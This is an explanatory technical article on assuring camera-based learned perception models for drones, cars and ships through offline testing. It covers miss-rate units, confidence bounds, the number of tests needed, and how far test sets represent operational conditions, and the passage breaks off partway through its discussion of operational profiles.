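# Can sampled offline testing assure learned perception models in aircraft, ships and road vehicles?

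## What is tested, and what would it mean to assure it?

A learned perception model turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of a vehicle's surroundings. Engineers train the model on examples instead of writing out rules. Aircraft, ships and road vehicles increasingly use such models to find and follow other traffic, people and obstacles. Before anyone relies on a model, somebody has to judge whether it is good enough, and much of the evidence comes from running it on a limited amount of recorded data.

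### From image to manoeuvre

A small drone that flies beyond its operator's sight must keep clear of other aircraft, including those without a working transponder. Radar is often too heavy for it and draws too much power, so the remaining option is cameras. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

The camera delivers greyscale images of 2448 by 2048 pixels, in which another aircraft may be fewer than 15 pixels wide. Software compares two successive images and cancels out the camera's motion, so that anything moving against the background stands out. A neural network then searches the full image for likely aircraft, and a heavier network examines small crops around the four strongest candidates. This produces a list of detections, each with a box around the object, an estimated distance, and an estimate of how far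 the object's centre has shifted since the previous image. Another network removes boxes that resemble known false alarms.

Each detection belongs to a single image. To link detections over time, the system takes an object's current position and subtracts its estimated shift since the previous image. If the result is close to an object in the previous image, the new detection gets that object's identity number. Otherwise, it gets a new number. The linked detections form a track. Multi-object tracking does this for several objects at once, and it introduces its own errors, such as changing an aircraft's identity number partway through.

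From the track, a filter estimates how fast the object moves across the image, and the growth of the box gives the time to closest approach. If the area of the box grows from $a_1$ to $a_2$ over an interval $\Delta t$, the estimate is

$$t = \frac{\Delta t}{\sqrt{a_2/a_1} - 1}$$

If a bounding box grows from 10 by 10 pixels to 11 by 11 in one second, the estimated time to closest approach is ten seconds. If the second box is one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the estimate drops to five seconds.

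AirTrack stops at this point, and a separate function or a pilot decides whether to turn. Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a similar traffic detector for aircraft. Aviation Today (2021) lists its parts as cameras, a neural network, processing before and after the network, and a tracking and filtering stage. Automated cars also separate perception from planning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes perception software that passes a list of surrounding objects to a planner. That list can be wrong about whether an object exists, what it is, where it is or how fast it moves.

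### How a sampled offline test works

Offline testing means running a model on recorded or generated data, where its outputs do not affect the inputs it receives next. AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, a public competition for drone cameras, shows the whole procedure.

A sampled test set is the finite selection of images, clips or encounters on which somebody judges a model. In one example, two aircraft fitted with sensors flew planned approaches designed to cover a wide range of distances, closing speeds and angles, and the organisers cut the recordings into clips of about two minutes. The public release, AWS's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset*, holds 4,943 clips and more than 5.9 million images. People drew a box by hand around every visible airborne object, and satellite positioning supplied the distance to the other aircraft in the planned approach. The organisers held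 back some recordings from the competitors as the test set, and no day's flying contributed to both the training and test data.

The model runs on these recordings, and a scoring program compares its boxes with the hand-drawn ones. A box that overlaps a hand-drawn one enough counts as a match, and a box that has very little overlap with any labelled object counts as a false alarm. The program ignores boxes in between, because nobody can exactly label an object only a few pixels in size. It also gives neither credit nor penalty for detecting a passing bird or an unplanned aircraft, so the detection score covers only the planned aircraft. A different set of reasonable scoring rules would produce a different final number from the same outputs.

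In offline testing, the images are already recorded, so the model's outputs cannot change its later inputs. Hoss and colleagues call this open-loop testing and note that it lets developers run many versions of a perception algorithm on the same raw data. In closed-loop testing, which takes place in a simulator or a real vehicle, the model's outputs change the vehicle's motion and therefore the model's later inputs. A false alarm can make the drone turn, and AIcrowd warns that leaving the planned route raises the chance of meeting objects that the camera had not captured. No recording of the original route contains those objects. Even a flight test is open-loop if nothing acts on the model's outputs.

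### A failure rate needs a unit

The miss rate is the share of objects or encounters that a model fails to detect in time. An encounter begins when the system should first detect an object that matters to safety and ends when the object is past. Developers can count misses in at least four ways.

| Unit | What counts as a miss | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | A labelled aircraft in one image without a matching box | All labelled aircraft in all images |
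| Object | An aircraft that the tracker follows for too little of its time in view | All aircraft in the recordings |
| Encounter | An aircraft that the system does not track steadily early enough to act | All encounters |
| Hour | As for an encounter | Hours of operation |

The gaps between these can be very large. Ghosh and colleagues report that the same version of AirTrack found 46 per cent of aircraft when they counted image by image, and 96 per cent when they counted by encounter. The figures differ because detection gets worse with distance, and the count by image includes many images of faraway aircraft. An encounter counts as detected if AirTrack tracks the other aircraft steadily for only three seconds before it comes within 2,000 feet.

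Even a detection rate per encounter depends on how detection is defined. AIcrowd considers aircraft within 700 metres, and requires three seconds of tracking either before the range falls to 300 metres or at the start of the encounter. At the highest closing speed in the data, 70 metres per second, the range falls from 700 to 300 metres in less than six seconds. A tracker called SiamMOT detects 67 per cent of encounters on AIcrowd's page and 94 per cent in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues. These figures cannot be compared because the test data, the definitions and the limits on false alarms all differ.

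False alarms have the same problem. AIcrowd allows 0.0005 false boxes per image in one of its two rankings and 0.5 false alarms per hour in the other. At ten images a second, the first limit is 18 false boxes an hour. That is 36 times the number in the hourly limit, but the two aren't directly comparable because the hourly limit counts a false track as one alarm however many images it lasts.

A safety target usually limits harm per hour or per flight, and only error rates per encounter or per hour come close to measuring that. Multiplying the error rate per encounter by the number of encounters per hour gives the error rate per hour. A detector that misses 4 per cent of encounters will miss, on average, one aircraft every 25 hours if it meets one every hour, and one every 2,500 hours if it meets one every 100 hours.

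Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, from the safety target down to the image. His example is a camera system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot is also watching for the signs, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of how the parts fail together leaves 4 failures in 10,000 flights for signs that the learned component misses. Pai assumes two signs per flight, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000. The system has 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign once enough of them contain a detection. Deriving a tolerable miss rate per image requires both this confirmation rule and the limit per sign.

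That last step depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose each sign appears in 12 images, three detections are enough to confirm it, and the model misses the sign in half of all images. If the misses were independent, the model would fail to confirm about 2 per cent of signs. If it instead detected half the signs in every image and the other half in none, it would fail to confirm 50 per cent, with the same miss rate per image.

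### Three claims that are easy to confuse

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes two example claims from an earlier template for arguing that an automated vehicle is safe. The first is that the vehicle crashes no more than 89 times per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. The second is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template has no argument linking the detector's percentage to the crash rate. Linking them requires another claim, about how often the detector fails in use, which needs separate support.

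**The score on a test set** measures how one version of a model performs on one collection of files. Anyone with the files, the model and the scoring program can check it, and it stays true even if the recordings resemble nothing the vehicle will meet.

**The failure rate in operation** is a prediction. It needs an operational domain, meaning the stated conditions (places, weather, light, traffic, speeds) in which a system may be used. It also needs an operational profile, which is how often each of those conditions occurs in real use. The profile matters because of an oddity that Pai spells out. A trained model that no longer learns is deterministic: the same image always produces the same output, right or wrong. Any randomness comes from the inputs. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as

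$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[\text{output for } x \text{ is wrong}] \; p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the next input and the bracket equals 1 for a wrong output and 0 otherwise. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same definition for classifiers, with the operational profile as $p(x)$. Their unit is a single input, so the conversion to encounters still has to follow.

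A change of profile changes the result even if the model stays the same. A detector might miss 1 per cent of aircraft seen against the sky and 10 per cent of those seen against the ground. On a test set with 80 per cent of its aircraft against the sky, roughly the proportion in the competition data, it would miss 2.8 per cent. On a drone that meets half its traffic against the ground, it would miss 5.5 per cent. The competition's approaches were designed for variety, which is sensible for challenging a detector but gives a poor estimate of how often it will fail.

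To get from the score to the failure rate, a developer has to show that the test cases match the operational profile, or reweight them until they do. The labels must be correct, and there must be enough independent cases to support an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence. The developer must also show that the software on board performs like the software in the test. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), places the test-set evaluation before engineers move the model to its onboard hardware, and requires a fresh check of its performance afterwards. Methods for defining the domain are still incomplete. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the design domain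 of its learned component, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds only limited guidance on deriving one from the other.

**The safety of the vehicle** is a claim about accidents. Hoss and colleagues say that safety belongs to the whole system and that perception "can at best be reliable". Dong and colleagues use "safety" and "reliability" interchangeably for failures that bear on safety, because the statistics are the same. But somebody still has to establish which failures bear on safety, and the detector's outputs alone are not enough to do that.

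Salay and colleagues propose doing this by multiplying three quantities for each hazard: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the model then makes a harmful sequence of errors, and how often such a sequence ends in a crash. Their example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Failing to detect an oncoming car in one image may have no effect, but missing it over several images can cause the waiting car to turn into its path.

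Suppose, using invented figures, that the drone meets an aircraft on a collision course once in 1,000 flight hours, fails to detect 4 per cent of those aircraft, and collides with one in ten of the undetected ones. That makes four collisions per million flight hours. The 4 per cent has to be measured on collision courses rather than averaged over all traffic, because an aircraft on a collision course barely moves across the image and may be harder to detect.

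The products for all hazards are then added up, together with an allowance for unlisted hazards. For cars, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6 per cent uncovered. This relies on the large assumption, which they note, that machines will crash in the same situations as people. The sum also depends on the planner, the brakes and everything else working as designed, so those parts need separate evidence.

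### Who has to be convinced

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim holds. The justification is usually set out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on something people can inspect, such as a test report. Dong and colleagues replace "acceptably safe", which is too vague to test, with a list of safety requirements, so they also need to argue that meeting the list is enough. Salay and colleagues want every step inside the argument to be deductive, which leaves generalising from samples to the bottom of the argument, where evidence such as test scores supports the smallest claims.

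Certification, or approval, is an authority's acceptance that a product meets its rules. Before approaching the authorities, a developer usually has to convince its own safety engineers and the vehicle manufacturer that buys the detector. EASA sets common rules for European aviation, while national authorities certify individual aircraft. At sea, the state whose flag a ship flies and the classification society that surveys it have comparable roles. For automated lane keeping on roads, Hoss and colleagues describe a United Nations regulation under which the manufacturer demonstrates compliance to a body called a technical service. The US guidance they reviewed in 2021 left manufacturers to follow and document their own safety processes.

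A developer's own finding of compliance does not bind any of these bodies. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that AirTrack satisfies a drone standard published by the standards organisation ASTM for two combinations of speed and manoeuvrability. The standard requires at least a 95 per cent probability of tracking an intruder at a given range, but does not specify how to calculate that probability. Ghosh and colleagues used the share of aircraft detected at each distance. An authority could instead apply the requirement to whole encounters and ask for a different test.

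## How many tests does a reliability claim need?

Suppose a detector is tested on 100 aircraft and finds every one in time. A detector that misses one aircraft in 50 on average would also get through that test without a miss about 13 per cent of the time. Any test result is compatible with a range of true failure rates, and the upper end of that range depends on the number of tests.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, require a test set to be complete, representative and large enough. The arithmetic below addresses only size. It assumes that the set is complete and representative and that the tests are independent, but successive images from one video are not independent.

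### A test without failures

Let $p$ be the true miss rate per encounter. The chance of getting through $n$ independent encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound at 95 per cent is the miss rate $p_U$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the 100 aircraft above, the bound is 2.95 per cent. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 encounters without a miss ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, rounded up).

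The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test procedure. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 aircraft would pass this test 5 per cent of the time. A detector that passes does not therefore have a 95 per cent probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the detector was to be good enough before the test.

A detector that meets the claim can also fail the test. One that misses 1 aircraft in 3,000 has a third of the miss rate the claim allows, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a detector would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 28,000.

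A developer can soften this by allowing some misses and running more tests. The bound is then the miss rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ misses or fewer is 5 per cent:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_U^{\,i} (1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The bound is about $4.7/n$ with one miss and about $6.3/n$ with two, so the claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 or 6,290 encounters respectively. If the test allows two misses, a detector that misses 1 in 5,700 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of passing.

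The developer has to choose the number of allowed misses before the test starts. If a team plans for 2,995 encounters with no misses allowed, but extends the test to 4,740 when it sees one miss and passes the detector if there are no more, the chance of passing a detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

Repairing the model after a miss is a bigger problem. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that running software for 10,000 hours without a failure is different from running it for 10,000 hours and fixing ten faults along the way. Testing has to start again after any change unless somebody can show that the earlier results still apply. Showing this is difficult for a learned model, because retraining it to catch one missed aircraft can change its output for every other image.

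### Measuring an ordinary error rate

Many tests have the more modest aim of estimating an error rate that everyone expects to be well above zero, such as the 4 per cent of encounters that AirTrack missed. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result in probability theory, gives a sample size that works whatever the true rate is. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable margin, then

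$$P\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and the margin to one percentage point gives $n = \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 independent samples. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed.

Estimating an error rate to within one percentage point takes 18,400 samples under Hoeffding's inequality, while 2,995 can support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent. The first number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50 per cent, where the results vary most by chance. Results vary much less when failures are rare, so at a miss rate of around 4 per cent, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of one point with only about 1,500 samples.

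For rare failures, the number of tests needed depends heavily on the formula. Supporting a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with a failure-free test takes about 1.5 million encounters under the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, but only 2,995 under the zero-failure formula. A result of "0.1 per cent, give or take one percentage point" cannot support that claim, because the margin is ten times the target.

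### Why not use the training data?

Developers usually have far more training data than test data, so a guarantee based on the training data would be convenient. Complexity-based generalisation bounds attempt to provide one by taking the model's error rate on its training examples and adding a penalty for the range of models that training could have produced.

The penalty is necessary because training selects a model for its good performance on those examples. A flexible enough network can memorise them and still fail on new ones. The bound therefore has to hold for all the candidate models at once. If there are $M$ candidates, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding up the chances of error gives a margin of

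$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

with 95 per cent confidence. A network with one million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln M$ is about 22 million. With a million independent training images, the margin is about 330 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 110 billion images.

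A held-out test set plays no part in training, so there is only one candidate to test, $\ln M$ is zero, and the requirement falls back to 18,400 samples. Some measures of complexity, such as how far a network can be compressed, work better than counting weights, and some of the resulting bounds fall below 100 per cent. For large networks, these bounds are still usually much looser than a held-out bound because they have to allow for training having chosen the network from many candidates.

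A held-out set loses some of this advantage when developers use it to choose between models. If a team scores 100 finished versions on the same encounters and keeps one that missed nothing, it needs about 7,600 failure-free encounters to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. Adjusting the model after each score makes the problem worse because the test set gradually becomes training data.

### From encounters to miles and hours

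The zero-failure formula also works for rates per hour or per mile if failures occur independently and at a constant rate. Civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is on the order of one in a billion hours. Showing that a system fails less often than that takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit running continuously.

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND. They treated every mile as a trial with the same small chance of failure and used the 2013 US rates as their benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the results below are for 95 per cent confidence.

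| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate below the benchmark, if the car is really 20 per cent better (80 per cent chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

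A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and more than 500 years to cover 11 billion.

Showing an improvement takes so much longer because it involves telling two similar rates apart. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the car's true rate, the number of miles is

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

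where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent and 0.842 sets the chance of success at 80 per cent. The difference between the rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. For a car that is 5 per cent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock arrive at 215 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 brings the requirement for a 20 per cent improvement down to 5 billion miles, but a car that really is 20 per cent better would then have only an even chance of proving it.

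Some of Kalra and Paddock's assumptions make the task look easier than it is. They treat the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also treat deaths as independent events, but one crash can kill several people. The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but few developers could put that many cars on the road before approval. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving needs support from simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

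### The case against relying on tests alone

Two papers from 1993 made a similar argument about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it just met that target, it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

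They then examined possible shortcuts, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the faults left by then would rarely cause a failure.

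In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Another shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can expose joint failures in unreliable programs, but in very reliable ones they are too rare to observe. If two versions failed together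 once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately built versions tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of encounters are hard, and that each of two cameras misses 10 per cent of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each camera then misses 1 aircraft in 1,000. Both will miss the same aircraft once in 10,000 encounters, whereas multiplying their individual rates would give once in a million.

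*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) calculates a hazard rate below one per 10 million hours for an obstacle detector on freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras as the only sensors. The design has three subsystems with two channels each, and the calculation relies on redundant channels being statistically independent. Cameras facing the same track in the same fog are unlikely to be fully independent, so confidence in the result depends on the evidence for that assumption.

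Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without failing. Without other evidence, an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first. Evidence from before the test can shorten it, but that evidence has to be very strong. In one of their examples, a developer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of surviving a million essentially has to believe before testing that the system is that reliable.

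A development method's good track record gives only limited assurance about the next system it produces. If the method has produced an adequate system in all $n$ of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten uses, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of being inadequate.

Software reliability may still be measurable despite these arguments. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a numerical limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on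 the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each output is correct. For perception models, that method usually depends on human labels. If labelers overlook 1 aircraft in 1,000, the test cannot support a claim that the model misses only 1 in 10,000, because the model may miss the same aircraft they did. Replaying a recording on thousands of computers adds no new encounters.

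### How conventional software gets approved without such tests

Airliners have depended on software for decades without anyone first testing it for 3 billion hours. A defender of learned perception could fairly ask why learned models should face a harder test.

The aviation industry's software guidance, DO-178C, does not use failure rates for software. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The guidance relies on a disciplined development process in which engineers write down what the software must do, trace the code to those requirements, and review and test whether it meets them. The process is more demanding when a failure would have more serious consequences.

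Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, calls the result a conundrum. Safety targets for a whole aircraft are probabilities, while software assurance is about correctness, and it is unclear how more assurance produces a lower probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini were harsher in 1993, arguing that authorities required a very low failure probability, accepted that nobody could demonstrate it, and approved the software by a method that fell far short of the assurance needed.

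Daniels and Tudor reply that in nearly 30 years, investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178C or its predecessor and failed to implement its requirements correctly. They also object to the statistics, because past running time is a poor guide when the condition that triggers a failure has not yet occurred. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail on 29 February 2020. The example holds even though Tudor's company sells tools for proving software correct, which gives him a commercial interest in the alternative.

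The record is impressive, but it accumulated after approval, so it is better evidence for today's methods than it was for the original decisions. It also excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in this group and call requirements the weak link.

Nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognising an aircraft 15 pixels wide. Wiesbrock and Großmann list poor requirements as typical of learned systems, along with errors that engineers can barely fix without retraining. Engineers can still apply conventional methods to the code that runs the network, but they cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement as they can a line of code.

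Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that software may contain no faults, but little evidence of its failure rate if faults remain. A short conventional program might be free of faults, but a detector that misses 4 per cent of encounters in a test is known to be imperfect, so its developer needs to measure how often it fails. Good practice still helps to produce a better model, but it cannot replace that measurement.

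A more promising approach is to design the vehicle so that no single model needs an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini mention draft guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability needed.

### Which targets are within reach?

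Only a test that contains a relevant object counts towards a miss rate. An hour of empty sky can reveal false alarms but not misses. A drone that meets one aircraft every 100 hours would have to fly for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years without a break, to collect 2,995 encounters.

The same rule applies separately to each condition in the operational domain. If 80 per cent of those 2,995 aircraft appear against the sky, the other 599 appear against the ground. With no misses, the bound for those 599 is about 1 in 200. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes another 2,396 encounters with aircraft seen against the ground.

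Staged encounters save time, and splitting the safety target into separate rates can save much more. The invented drone from the previous section meets one aircraft on a collision course per 1,000 hours, and one in ten undetected aircraft leads to a collision. If the target is one collision in 10 million flight hours, the detector may miss 1 in 1,000 aircraft on collision courses, which takes 2,995 failure-free encounters to support. Demonstrating the same target through flight hours alone would take 30 million hours without a collision. The saving depends on good evidence for how often collision courses occur and how often an undetected aircraft leads to a collision.

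An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies similar arithmetic to software with a history of use. According to Daniels and Tudor, its strictest level requires 300,000 failure-free demands for a system that acts only occasionally, or 3 billion failure-free hours for one that runs continuously, both at 95 per cent confidence. The figures below also use 95 per cent confidence and assume independent, representative tests with no failures.

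| Target | Tests needed | Feasibility before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Misses below 1 in 100 encounters | 299 encounters | Realistic with staged encounters |
| Misses below 1 in 1,000 encounters | 2,995 encounters | Demanding but possible; the public airborne dataset has 4,943 clips, though these are not necessarily independent encounters |
| Misses below 1 in 10,000 encounters | 29,956 encounters | Probably needs recordings from a whole fleet, with extremely accurate labels |
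| Misses below 1 in 100,000 encounters | 299,572 encounters | Doubtful with real encounters; simulation can supply the number but needs its own validation |
| Deaths no higher than the US rate for 2013 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving continuously |
| Failures below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3.4 years for 1,000 vehicles running continuously |
| Failures below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | Out of reach; 342 years for 1,000 vehicles running continuously |

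## When does a test set represent real operation?

Observing 2,995 failure-free encounters supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 only if each encounter is drawn at random from the operational profile, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, in the proportions in which they will occur. Adding tests tightens the bound even if they are not drawn this way, so a very large test set from the wrong conditions can give a very tight bound that does not apply to the vehicle.

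### How recordings end up in a test set

In a random sample, chance alone decides which encounters from the vehicle's operation become tests. Nobody can sample future operation, but recording everything in ordinary service comes close. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, give the example of a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, the collection works as a random sample for that hospital. Applying the result to nearby hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar. A ferry operator could likewise record every crossing on one route for a year, but would have to assume that another route is similar before applying the result there.

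Stratified sampling divides operation into conditions, such as clear weather and fog, and takes a random sample within each. The tester then weights the results by how often each condition occurs. The tester can therefore run many tests in a rare condition without distorting the overall rate, if the weights are right.

A convenience sample consists of whatever data were easy to obtain. Recorded transport data are usually convenience samples, because crews record when the vehicle, staff and weather permit, which tends to favour daylight, mild conditions and places near the base. Developers can correct the balance by setting quotas, for example 500 clips in rain and 500 at night. But quotas fix only the size of each group, so a team could still fill its rain quota in one wet afternoon at one airport. Goldman and Tsotsos cite survey research in which quota samples did worse than good random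 ones.

### The same model in a different mix

Suppose a detector misses 0.1 per cent of encounters in clear weather and 10 per cent in fog. If 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, the overall miss rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 10\% \approx 0.2\%$$

If 20 per cent happen in fog, it is

$$0.80 \times 0.1\% + 0.20 \times 10\% = 2.08\%$$

The miss rate has grown tenfold although the model has not changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. An operator can cause it by moving a drone from an inland site to the coast.

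A test set with little fog gives little warning of this. If 1 per cent of 2,995 random encounters happen in fog, that is about 30 encounters, and the detector would miss about three of them. Three misses in 30 are compatible with a miss rate in fog of anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent, so the overall miss rate when 20 per cent of encounters happen in fog could be from 0.5 to 5.4 per cent. The model's confidence scores are not a dependable warning either, because changes in the environment can lead to wrong predictions with high confidence (*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 2025).

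Two careful testers can therefore report different results for the same model. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94 per cent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86 per cent. A customer who had been promised 90 per cent would accept the classifier on the first report and reject it on the second.

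### Conditions that are missing altogether

A condition that occurs once in 10,000 encounters is absent from a random sample of 10,000 with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

A random sample needs about 30,000 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of including a condition that occurs once in 10,000. There may also be many such conditions. If 1,000 different ones each occur at that rate, together they make up a tenth of operation, and a random sample of 10,000 encounters will miss about 370 of them.

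Ten thousand random tests without a failure support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. That bound is high enough to allow for a rare condition that the tests missed and in which the model always fails. It does not allow for conditions missing from a convenience sample. If nobody recorded at night, the test set contains no night encounters, and adding a million daytime recordings would not change that.

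### Covering conditions and estimating their frequency

A test set covers the operational domain if it contains every relevant condition. To represent operation, it must also contain those conditions in the proportions in which they occur in operation. Methods for finding a model's weaknesses usually aim at coverage.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow from software engineering the idea that a good test is one likely to expose a defect. Their process has four steps:

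1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as how many pairs of conditions the test set contains, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Measure the test set and add data where it falls short.
3. Run the model on the additions and keep those that lower its score.
4. Repeat with another measure if needed.

When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic snow to images for a stop-sign recogniser, its miss rate per image rose from 3.33 to 32.6 per cent. They also tested a model that marks railway track in images. Its test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7 per cent) but no fog, because fog was not on the list of labels. Adding synthetic fog to every image cut the average overlap between the predicted and labelled areas from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. Near-complete coverage of the listed labels therefore does not show that a test set covers conditions missing from the list.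 Sahu and Carlan also note that a single image is enough to count a condition as covered.

The process can reveal with little effort that snow is a problem. It cannot measure how often the recogniser will fail in service, because the third step selects for failures. Estimating that rate requires knowing how often stop signs appear in snow. If 2 per cent do and the rest resemble the original images, the overall miss rate is 3.9 per cent. If 10 per cent do, it is 6.3 per cent. Both figures assume that synthetic snow is as difficult as real snow.

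Wiesbrock similarly objects that combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions with few tests, includes roughly equal numbers of common and rare cases, so its average score does not describe operation. A stratified test set can both cover rare conditions and estimate performance in operation if the tester scores each condition separately and weights the scores by how often the conditions occur. Suppose the detector misses 1 of 1,000 encounters in clear weather and 100 of 1,000 in fog. Pooling the results gives a miss rate of 5.05 per cent, but if only 1 per cent of encounters in operation are in fog, the weighted rate is about 0.2 per cent.

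### Where the proportions come from

Weighting requires an operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out, in a comparison with other fields, that automated vehicles need probabilities for the conditions within their operational domain, not just a list of possible scenarios.

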